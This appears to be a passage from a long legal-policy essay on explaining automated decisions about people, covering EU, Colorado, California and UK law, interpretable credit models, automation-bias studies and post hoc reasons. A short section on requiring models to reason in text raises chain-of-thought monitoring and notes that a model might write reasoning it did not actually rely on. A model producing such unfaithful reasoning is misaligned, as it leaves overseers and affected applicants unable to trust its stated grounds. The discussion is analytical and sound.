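In 2022 the EU's highest court considered self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. The case concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to hand over booking records, which national units search for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The units can compare the records with databases or with "pre-determined criteria", and an official must review each match.

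The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the units may not use a machine learning system that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. More broadly, the judges reasoned that because AI is opaque, it "might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program flagged someone. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger might lose her right to an effective remedy because she would struggle to argue that the match was discriminatory.

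Lawyers disagree about what this prohibition covers. Marc Rotenberg, writing in the ELI Newsletter (2022), saw a red line for machine learning techniques, which typically rely on statistical inference. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call its exact scope debatable in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). The text favours a narrow reading, since the judges described systems that change their own criteria, which a fixed model doesn't do.

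A fixed model with latent reasoning would still be hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. The criteria must be specific and must take account of facts in the passenger's favour, and officials must review them regularly. It's hard to see how officials could review criteria that nobody can state. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must also be able to examine all the grounds for the decision, including how the programs work.

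### Rudin's case for models that people can read

A ban would have few drawbacks if an explainable system could do the job equally well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it usually can. She contrasts black boxes, which are either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, with interpretable models, which have a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

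People often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If its predictions match the original's 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even an imitation that makes nearly the same predictions may use different factors. For example, it might predict a defendant's rearrest from race when the original used age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

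Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules did about as well. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

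Staff are also more likely to make a mistake when entering answers to a long questionnaire. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Rudin also disputes that black boxes are generally more accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about the same when the data are structured and the factors meaningful. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms could.

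She suggests two rules. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She thinks the stronger rule might bar some commercial credit scoring models, but warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

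Both proposals are milder than barring unexplained systems from making decisions. Rudin's stronger rule would let a lender keep a black box that was more accurate than any interpretable model, even if the lender did not know why the system refused anyone.

### How much accuracy lenders would lose

Researchers often compare credit models by their area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid, so random guessing scores 0.5.

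Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, compared three models on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. Logistic regression, the industry's traditional method, scored 0.665. XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, scored 0.669. An interpretable model called an explainable boosting machine scored highest, at 0.674.

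In its basic form, the boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(loan amount) + …

A lender can plot each curve and see how much an applicant's income counted against her. The model can also learn from pairs of factors. In this study, one pair implied that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large ones. The researchers could see that this made little financial sense. Leaving out all such pairs barely reduced accuracy, and a version with 10 of the original 87 factors performed nearly as well as the full model.

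The result gives Rudin's view some support, but the team didn't tune the models extensively, and it regards the advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression as well established. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which ensembles, which combine many smaller models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05 on the scale above).

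Newer interpretable models may have closed some of that gap, though not everywhere. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model that adds up one curve per factor scored 0.900. The study favours keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, because on its data the explanations lost little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

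For ordinary credit data, using an interpretable model probably lowers AUC by a few points at most. A few points can matter to a bank. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce the capital that regulators require by 12.4% to 17%. Interpretable models can also be hard for people to follow. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to read as they grow.

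These comparisons don't settle the loan case. Rudin makes her strongest claims about structured data, but the applicant also sent a letter, which a scorecard can't evaluate.

### Requiring models to reason in text

A less drastic rule would let organisations use language models for decisions about people only if the models write out their reasoning. AI safety researchers have called for something similar, mainly so that developers can catch misbehaviour. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* urged developers to study how to preserve readable reasoning. Hashim reports that after the news about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some people argued for a norm that no company should take any step that might weaken monitoring, even to improve performance.

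These are appeals to developers. The EU's code of practice adds a duty to report on monitorability, but doesn't make monitorability a condition of use. Regulation B, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive all require reasons or an explanation, but none requires a model to reason in text. Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. This requirement will apply to recruitment and credit systems from December 2027, and it doesn't specify that the reasoning must be readable.

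Legislators who wanted to bar systems that cannot be explained would have to decide how much computation a model may do without writing it out as text. They might cap opaque serial depth, the longest unreadable stretch of a model's computation. A cap would help most with long tasks and might do little for a short one, such as deciding a loan application. The law could require written reasoning for every refusal, but the model might then write the reasoning without relying on it to reach the decision.

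### Objections to a ban

Private lenders and employers can fairly argue that the three rulings don't bind them. The French decision covers public administration, the Houston case rests on a constitutional clause that restrains government, and the EU judgment interprets a directive on passenger records. One reason to treat public bodies more strictly is that a teacher facing dismissal by the state has constitutional rights against it, while a borrower can try another bank. But trying another bank helps less if most banks rent the same model.

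American lenders already face something close to a conditional ban on systems they cannot explain, because Regulation B requires them to give accurate reasons however complex the system is.

The objection about access to credit is more serious. A more accurate model can approve more people at the same default rate, so a ban might shut out some who would have repaid. People with short credit histories could suffer most, because their best evidence may be a letter or bank statements that a scorecard can't fully use. This is plausible, but AUC figures don't show who would gain or lose. Lending Club's repayment data, for instance, cover only people who got loans.

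Some of the loss may be avoidable. The framework in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* adds a separate correction to a logistic regression for patterns the regression misses. The weight of the correction depends on how uncertain the regression's prediction is for each applicant. The lender can also calculate how interpretable each prediction is.

A legislator could also ban unexplained refusals but allow unexplained approvals. A lender would run an interpretable model first, then let a black-box model approve some of the applicants it rejected. The second step could only add approvals, provided the lender didn't tighten the first model to compensate. But an applicant rejected by both models would still want to know why the black box approved someone else, and the lender couldn't tell her.

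Nobody can directly inspect a human decision-maker's reasoning either, and psychologists have found that people often misreport their own reasons. A ban might return decisions to people whose explanations are no more faithful. A lender can also give a model the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, which it can't do with a loan officer.

Defenders of a ban answer that a lawyer can question a loan officer under oath, and that an employer can discipline an officer who discriminates. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect applicants at many lenders at once, while one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants he handles. These are good reasons to hold a person responsible for a refusal, but they don't show that the person's explanation will be any truer.

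## Notice, correction and human review in place of fuller reasons

A rejected applicant may not care much about an explanation, faithful or not, if she can get a better decision. The woman in the loan case wrote a letter explaining why her pay stopped for five weeks. She already knew what is in a notice that reads "gap in employment; income", so she would probably rather have a person at the bank read her letter.

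In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that most people have the time or expertise to use an explanation of an algorithm. They also worried that the debate about explanations was distracting lawyers from other tools, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risky systems before using them.

Human review suits models that reason in hidden states, because a loan officer can read six months of bank statements without knowing anything about the model. Colorado has come closest to writing this view into law, though one of the law's definitions also includes a requirement about the model's reasons.

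### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* before it took effect. The Senate passed the bill 34–1 and the House 57–6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas that include lending, employment, housing, education and insurance.

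The Act covers a system if its output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. A score can therefore count even if a human makes the final decision. But the Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It therefore gives the applicant no rights if an underwriter refuses the loan because a model's summary left out her explanation of the gap.

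Deployers must give notice that they use a covered system, and can do so through a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain her rights and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the data. She can then ask for instructions on obtaining and correcting her personal data, and for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

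Nothing in this list expressly requires a reason. A lender could arguably describe the system's role by writing that a language model recommended declining the application and that an underwriter agreed.

The right to correct data also doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a deposit figure fixed if the model misread it, but the lender doesn't have to correct the model's inference from her letter that she would soon lose her new job, because that is a prediction. If the inference exists only in the model's hidden states, perhaps nobody will know the model made it.

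A lender needn't send a second letter if the adverse action notice it already sends under federal law also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender can meet them by adding a short statement about the system and instructions for using the state rights. The loan applicant would then get the principal reasons under federal law and a chance of human review under state law. The rejected accounts manager would normally get only the chance of human review, unless the attorney general's rules give her more.

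### The factors a reviewer has to understand

The Act defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence available, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and "the principal factors used to generate the output".

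An applicant who has no right under the Act to the model's reasons is still entitled to a reviewer who understands them at least roughly. The deployer doesn't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets to the reviewer.

The phrase "principal factors" could plausibly mean either the factors the system uses in general or those it used for the particular output under review. On the first reading, a lender could give the reviewer the criteria in the model's instructions, such as income, employment and existing debt. The other items in the list give this reading some support, because they are general facts about the system. But the words "used to generate the output" more naturally refer to the particular output, and the model may have departed from those criteria.

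On the second reading, a lender with a latent-reasoning model needs some way to reconstruct, after the fact, how the model reached its output. The Act doesn't specify a method or a standard of accuracy, but a reviewer can't understand the factors that generated an output if the reconstruction names the wrong ones.

Suppose a senior underwriter ignores the model's recommendation, reads the statements and the letter, and makes a new decision. That may be the best review the applicant could hope for, but it falls outside the definition if nobody can tell the underwriter what drove the model's recommendation. The lender might reply that finding out isn't commercially reasonable. If that argument worked, deployers would owe a weaker review the harder their systems were to understand.

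A sensible regulator would probably accept the underwriter's fresh decision. Knowing the factors is most useful to a reviewer who wants to find out what went wrong, for example whether the model overlooked the letter, and less useful if she starts again from the evidence. But a lender that never learns why its model erred will repeat the mistake with later applicants.

### What the developer has to supply

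Many deployers rent their models, so the Act puts duties on developers too. A developer must give deployers instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and the information they reasonably need for their disclosures to consumers. A developer that withholds information must tell the deployer.

This chain of duties has some gaps. The developer must supply the information necessary for the section on disclosures, but for the section on human review it need only provide instructions. A deployer must disclose details such as the system's version and data sources only to the extent that the developer supplies them. And a developer has these duties only if it marketed, configured or contracted the system for use in such decisions. The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore have no duties to a lender that builds its own loan assessor on that model.

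In the first draft of the rules, the attorney general tried to strengthen this chain. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August, states that developers should include instructions, "as appropriate", for determining the reasoning and primary factors behind a specific output. A company that builds a product on another developer's language model would have to pass on that developer's documentation. A developer protecting trade secrets would still have to give deployers enough information.

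Even a cooperative developer can't tell deployers how to read a model's hidden states if it doesn't know how itself. It may be able to offer little more than a testing tool or advice to record the model's written reasoning.

### The attorney general's rules

The August draft went further than the Act by requiring deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. It would not be enough to refer to internal standards, but a deployer could cite "credit score and length of employment". If a reason rested on a score, the deployer would also have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant's deposit was doubled because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

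Under the draft, a deployer would also break the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. The CFPB took much the same position on credit in its withdrawn circular, and the draft extended it to jobs, housing and the other areas the Act covers. Under such a rule, human review would supplement the reasons rather than replace them. One could object that the legislature asked only for a description of the system's role. The department's best answer is probably that such a description isn't very meaningful if it omits the factors that counted against the person.

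Under the August draft, the human reviewer had to be, where feasible, someone who hadn't made the original decision, and couldn't use automated systems for help. The reviewer would have 45 days to answer and would have to give reasons specific to the evidence, not "a recitation of the ADMT's general logic" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). The applicant would then receive the reviewer's reasons rather than the automated system's.

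Under the draft, a reviewer wouldn't always have to reconsider the evidence. In its example of a store credit card, the reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the applicant's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal. This kind of check hardly works for a language model that reads a whole file and returns "decline", because there is no cut-off to check. The draft required the reviewer to reconsider the evidence in a housing example, where the reviewer suspects a malfunction and the company can't fix the system.

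The draft also put the burden on the deployer to show that a review isn't commercially reasonable. The relevant factors included cost, technical feasibility, the harm to the person and the deployer's size. Review would be presumed reasonable if the person faced severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. A refused personal loan might not qualify.

The department revised the draft on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and adopted final rules on 19 November, according to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Staney quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, which presumes that a rank, score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what else the recruiter considered and whether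 the recruiter had authority to disagree. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the final rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

#### What business and consumer groups wanted

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the October version of the presumption, which applied when the output was also "consistent with the outcome". The Chamber argued that this condition confuses correlation with causation. It said a trained reviewer who agrees with the system for independent reasons would trigger the presumption, so companies would have less incentive to pay for human review.

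A recruiter's agreement with a ranking doesn't prove that the ranking influenced her. An outsider has almost no way of showing what influenced her, but the employer can record what she looked at and how often she disagreed with the ranking. That is a decent reason to make the employer produce the evidence.

The Chamber also objected to giving people their scores, which it thought could help fraudsters and competitors work out how a model operates. It called the draft rule on human review too prescriptive, saying the Act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. That leaves out much of the Act's definition of human review, including the parts about primary evidence and principal factors.

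Other business groups focused on scope and timing. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's test for influence covers far more systems than California's. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, said that a company can't responsibly build a review operation, with qualified staff and access to primary evidence, in a few weeks. AFSA's complaint seems fair, since the final rules came out six weeks before they take effect.

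On the other side, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the department to strengthen the rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams also testified at the October hearing.

#### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before he sues. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

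According to Crenshaw, the department said in the October cover letter that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted a year's delay instead, partly because such a statement doesn't bind anyone later.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended because of a suit xAI filed in April. That suit challenged the 2024 law, which the new Act has replaced, so it isn't clear how far the suspension applies to the new Act. This uncertainty makes little difference in December 2026, because the new Act doesn't cover decisions made before 1 January 2027.

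### California requires more about the logic

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. They apply to a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

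Once a system is covered, California requires more explanation than Colorado's Act does. Before using the system, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect its output. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information to produce the output, what the output was, and how the business used it. California's requirement is closer to the "procedure and principles actually applied" in the European judgment than to a description of the system's role, and it poses the same difficulty for a model that reasons in hidden states.

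Businesses must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Hiring systems are exempt if they only assess ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

The accounts manager ranked 140th could therefore have different rights in the two states. No recruiter looked at her CV, so California's rules would probably cover the ranking if the employer is large enough. She could ask how the model processed her CV but might have no right to an appeal because of the hiring exception. In Colorado she could ask for a human review, but the Act itself does not entitle her to an explanation of the logic.

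California's rules do less for the loan applicant. They cover lending decisions, but the state's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and that information includes most of what a lender collects for a personal loan.

### The UK drops most of the ban and keeps the safeguards

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by automated means alone on nearly any lawful basis for using personal data, rather than only with a contract, legal authority or explicit consent. The tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

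In exchange, the organisation must tell people about the decisions it makes this way and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These duties are not limited to what is "commercially reasonable". They apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, a phrase the Act leaves largely for regulators and courts to interpret.

The new safeguards require "information about" the decision but don't mention reasons. Parliament kept the separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved, so a British loan applicant can still ask for an explanation. The reform mainly made it easier for organisations to automate decisions, which makes human review afterwards more important.

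### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People often follow a computer's advice when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

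Recruitment experiments have found similar results. Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online workers predict loan repayment and defendants' behaviour before trial. The workers couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed better. Green later examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look legitimate.

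The best evidence on the other side comes from real decisions. A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, whereas most participants in laboratory experiments have little beyond the case description and the machine's advice.

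Colorado's insistence on primary evidence makes sense because a reviewer who reads the applicant's letter may notice something the model missed, while one who sees only a score and a list of factors has little basis for disagreeing.

Training people and holding them accountable seem to help somewhat. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran flight simulations in which an automated aid sometimes failed. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. In a separate experiment, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds.

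Telling the reviewer the principal factors may help less than the legislature assumed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who reads a fluent account of why the model declined the loan might be more inclined to agree, and the account could also misdescribe the model. One precaution is to have the reviewer reach her own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and similar measures and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, though participants liked them less.

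More overriding isn't always better, either. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test to recommend candidates. They report that managers who overruled the test more often hired employees who left sooner.

Most of these studies concern people who see the machine's advice while making the original decision. An appeal is different because the applicant has complained and may have supplied new evidence, so the reviewer has a reason to suspect a mistake. American health insurance gives some idea of how often appeals can succeed, although people as well as software make the original refusals there. In 2023, private Medicare insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the refusals of advance approval that patients appealed, according to the health policy organisation KFF.

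Patients appealed only 11.7% of the refusals. Those who did probably had stronger cases than average, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong. But some people with good cases surely didn't appeal. A loan applicant who knows only that software played a part in the decision has little to help her judge whether an appeal is worthwhile or what to put in it.

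## Whether reasons written after the decision count

When a model reasons in hidden states, somebody nearly always has to work out the reasons after the decision. Critics object that such explanations are post hoc, a term that combines three separate complaints. The explanation may have come too late, it may not describe what produced the decision, or nobody responsible for the decision may endorse it.

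An explanation can be prompt, true or vouched for by a person without being all three. If a manager rejects a candidate because of her age and records "weak references" as the reason a minute later, the explanation is prompt and signed but false. A lender that reruns an application six weeks after its decision may find the true cause, but late. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer, so it is not late, but it may not reflect how the model reached that answer, and no person has vouched for it.

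Views of what the law requires differ on whether reasons written after the decision count. Under US credit law, the main concern is whether the reasons are accurate, while discrimination law treats a late change in the stated reasons as suspicious. People who would bar unexplainable systems tend to regard any reconstruction as a substitute for the real reasons.

### Late reasons from public bodies

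Courts have dealt with the timing of reasons most directly in cases about government decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred stock while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan that let other holders convert their preferred stock into shares of the new company but made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus interest. The SEC thought that rules of fairness already established by the courts required this, though it didn't accuse the managers of dishonesty.

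The courts had no such rule. In the Supreme Court, the SEC offered a better argument, based on its experience of how much control managers have over a reorganisation. The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to deal with abuses of that control. But the SEC hadn't relied on those powers when it made the order, and the Court judged the order by what the SEC did, "not by what it might have done". The SEC then reached the same result for its new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

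*DHS v. Regents* (2020) extended this approach to an official's own later explanation. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended DACA, a programme that let people who had come to the United States illegally as children stay and work for renewable periods. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department time to expand it. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that added two reasons: the programme was at least legally doubtful, and there were policy grounds for ending it.

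The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the reasons Nielsen had added. An agency whose reasons fall short can explain more fully what its reasoning was at the time, or it can make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had left the old decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reason. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, thought the rule against after-the-fact reasons restricted what an agency's lawyers could argue but not what the agency itself could say. The majority answered that the rule also applies when the agency itself gives the late reasons.

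English courts are slightly more willing to accept reasons given after the decision. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided in November 1995, a man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council refused because it wasn't satisfied that his family had suffered harassment in Greece and thought he could reasonably have stayed in his home there. By June 1994 the council had admitted that this reason was inaccurate, according to vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*. An officer then swore a statement that the real reason was that the man still had accommodation available in Greece.

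The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason with a later one. A court may admit later evidence to clarify reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, for instance if a typist left out a word. The purpose of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

The council lost even though it presented its late reason as the true one. English law therefore treats whether a reason is true and when it was given as separate questions. CASCAIDr, a legal advice charity for people who need social care, notes in *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W* (2017) that a court won't automatically admit late reasons, even if it is confident they are the original ones. The note is about a 1998 case in which the judge did agree to look at them. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons*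 (2013) describes a planning dispute in which the trial judge believed evidence that contradicted a committee's official reasons. The Court of Appeal held that he should have disregarded that evidence.

### What the rule is for

Once someone has sued, a public body knows which of its reasons are vulnerable and has a strong incentive to find others. Limiting it to the reasons it gave at the time makes inventing new ones less useful and gives the person affected a fixed set of reasons to answer. In *Regents*, three courts had already found flaws in Duke's explanation before Nielsen wrote hers, and the majority didn't want the challengers to have to respond to reasons that kept changing. Eidelson, who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, defends the refusal to consider Nielsen's memo in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

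The rule also keeps judges from doing the agency's job. An appeals court can uphold a lower court's correct result reached for the wrong reason, because the appeals court could have supplied the right legal reason itself. But it can't make a policy judgment that Congress left to the SEC, just as it can't find a fact that only a jury may find. Kevin Stack argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers, because it makes accountable officials adopt the grounds on which the government acts.

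*Chenery Unmasked* criticises the Supreme Court for stating the American rule categorically when accepting late reasons is sometimes sensible. If an agency is certain to reach the same result again, making it reconsider may only cause delay for the person affected. English judges can refuse a remedy in that situation, but under *Ermakov* they should do so only very exceptionally if the certainty depends on reasons that the public body produced after the case began.

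A public body that used a model with latent reasoning would have trouble relying on later reasons under either country's rule. Suppose a city housing office lets a model decide applications and writes to a man that he is "not eligible on the evidence provided". He sues, and the city's expert runs tests showing that the model refused him because of a missing tenancy record. The city would struggle to present this as a fuller account of its original reasoning, because no official had that reason in mind when the letter went out and the letter contains almost nothing to elaborate on. It would be safer for an official to decide the application again and write down why.

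### Private lenders and employers

These rules govern how courts review government decisions. They don't bind private lenders or employers, and some of the reasoning behind them doesn't carry over. A court hearing a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act isn't protecting a power that Congress entrusted to the lender. It would decide whether the lender broke the law and what it owes the applicant, and wouldn't usually send the application back for a fresh decision.

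A ban on late reasons would be unworkable, because private organisations normally write their notices after they decide. Regulation B allows 30 days for the notice. A lender can use the CFPB's methods for ranking scorecard factors after it has refused someone. A European applicant might not ask for an explanation until months after the decision. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate, and their accuracy doesn't depend on when they are written.

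The concern about invention applies much better to private organisations, for which the sensible cut-off is the first explanation given to the applicant. Suppose a lender's notice gives "length of employment" as the reason, and the applicant objects that she has worked for nine years. The lender might reply that it meant her five weeks without pay. That is elucidation, though it suggests that the notice wasn't specific enough. If the lender replies that the real problem was her existing debts, it has replaced the reason. An English court would probably disregard that second answer if it came from a council. In a private lawsuit, a court would hear it and let the applicant use the change against the lender, much as rejected job candidates use shifting explanations as evidence of pretext.

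This seems a better rule for private decisions than excluding later reasons. If the first notice was wrong, the applicant needs the right reason more than consistency, and a ban on corrections would reward a lender for repeating its mistake. Regulation B already excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors in notices, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them and corrects them as soon as possible. But a lender that guessed wrongly why its model rejected an applicant would struggle to call that a clerical error, so it might prefer not to check whether its guess was right.

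### How well people report their own reasons

Courts worry about people who invent reasons deliberately, but psychologists have found that people also give wrong reasons in good faith. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

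In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the prompted answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

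A third experiment is closer to the worry about the loan applicant's English. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said this had made them like him less. In fact, disliking him had made them find these traits irritating, since he had the same accent in both versions and only his behaviour differed.

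People also credited factors that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, some with a description of the baby's messy crib and some without it. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what caused their judgments. Instead, people pick a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. If that's correct, a loan officer who cites a gap in employment may be reporting what usually justifies a refusal rather than what led her to refuse this applicant.

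The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. A shopper who praised the knit of the stockings might have been right that it mattered to her, even if their position made the difference, and some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because people who interpret it that way misunderstand what introspection is supposed to detect.

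*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving a mistaken account of why they made a choice. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

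Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards they had suspected, they detected no more than 26%. Giving people unlimited time and faces that looked quite different didn't raise immediate detection above 27%. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that hadn't been swapped. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which couldn't have been why they chose the original. Others described the face they had really picked, so explanations sometimes still partly reflected the original reason. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were too timid to say so.

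These participants explained their choices within moments of making them, so even a prompt explanation can be false. But underwriting a loan is very different from picking a face. A loan officer has lending criteria, documents and often a form to fill in as she reads, and these may keep her explanation closer to how she actually decided. The experiments show that sincere explanations can be wrong, but they don't measure how often a loan officer's are.

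### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

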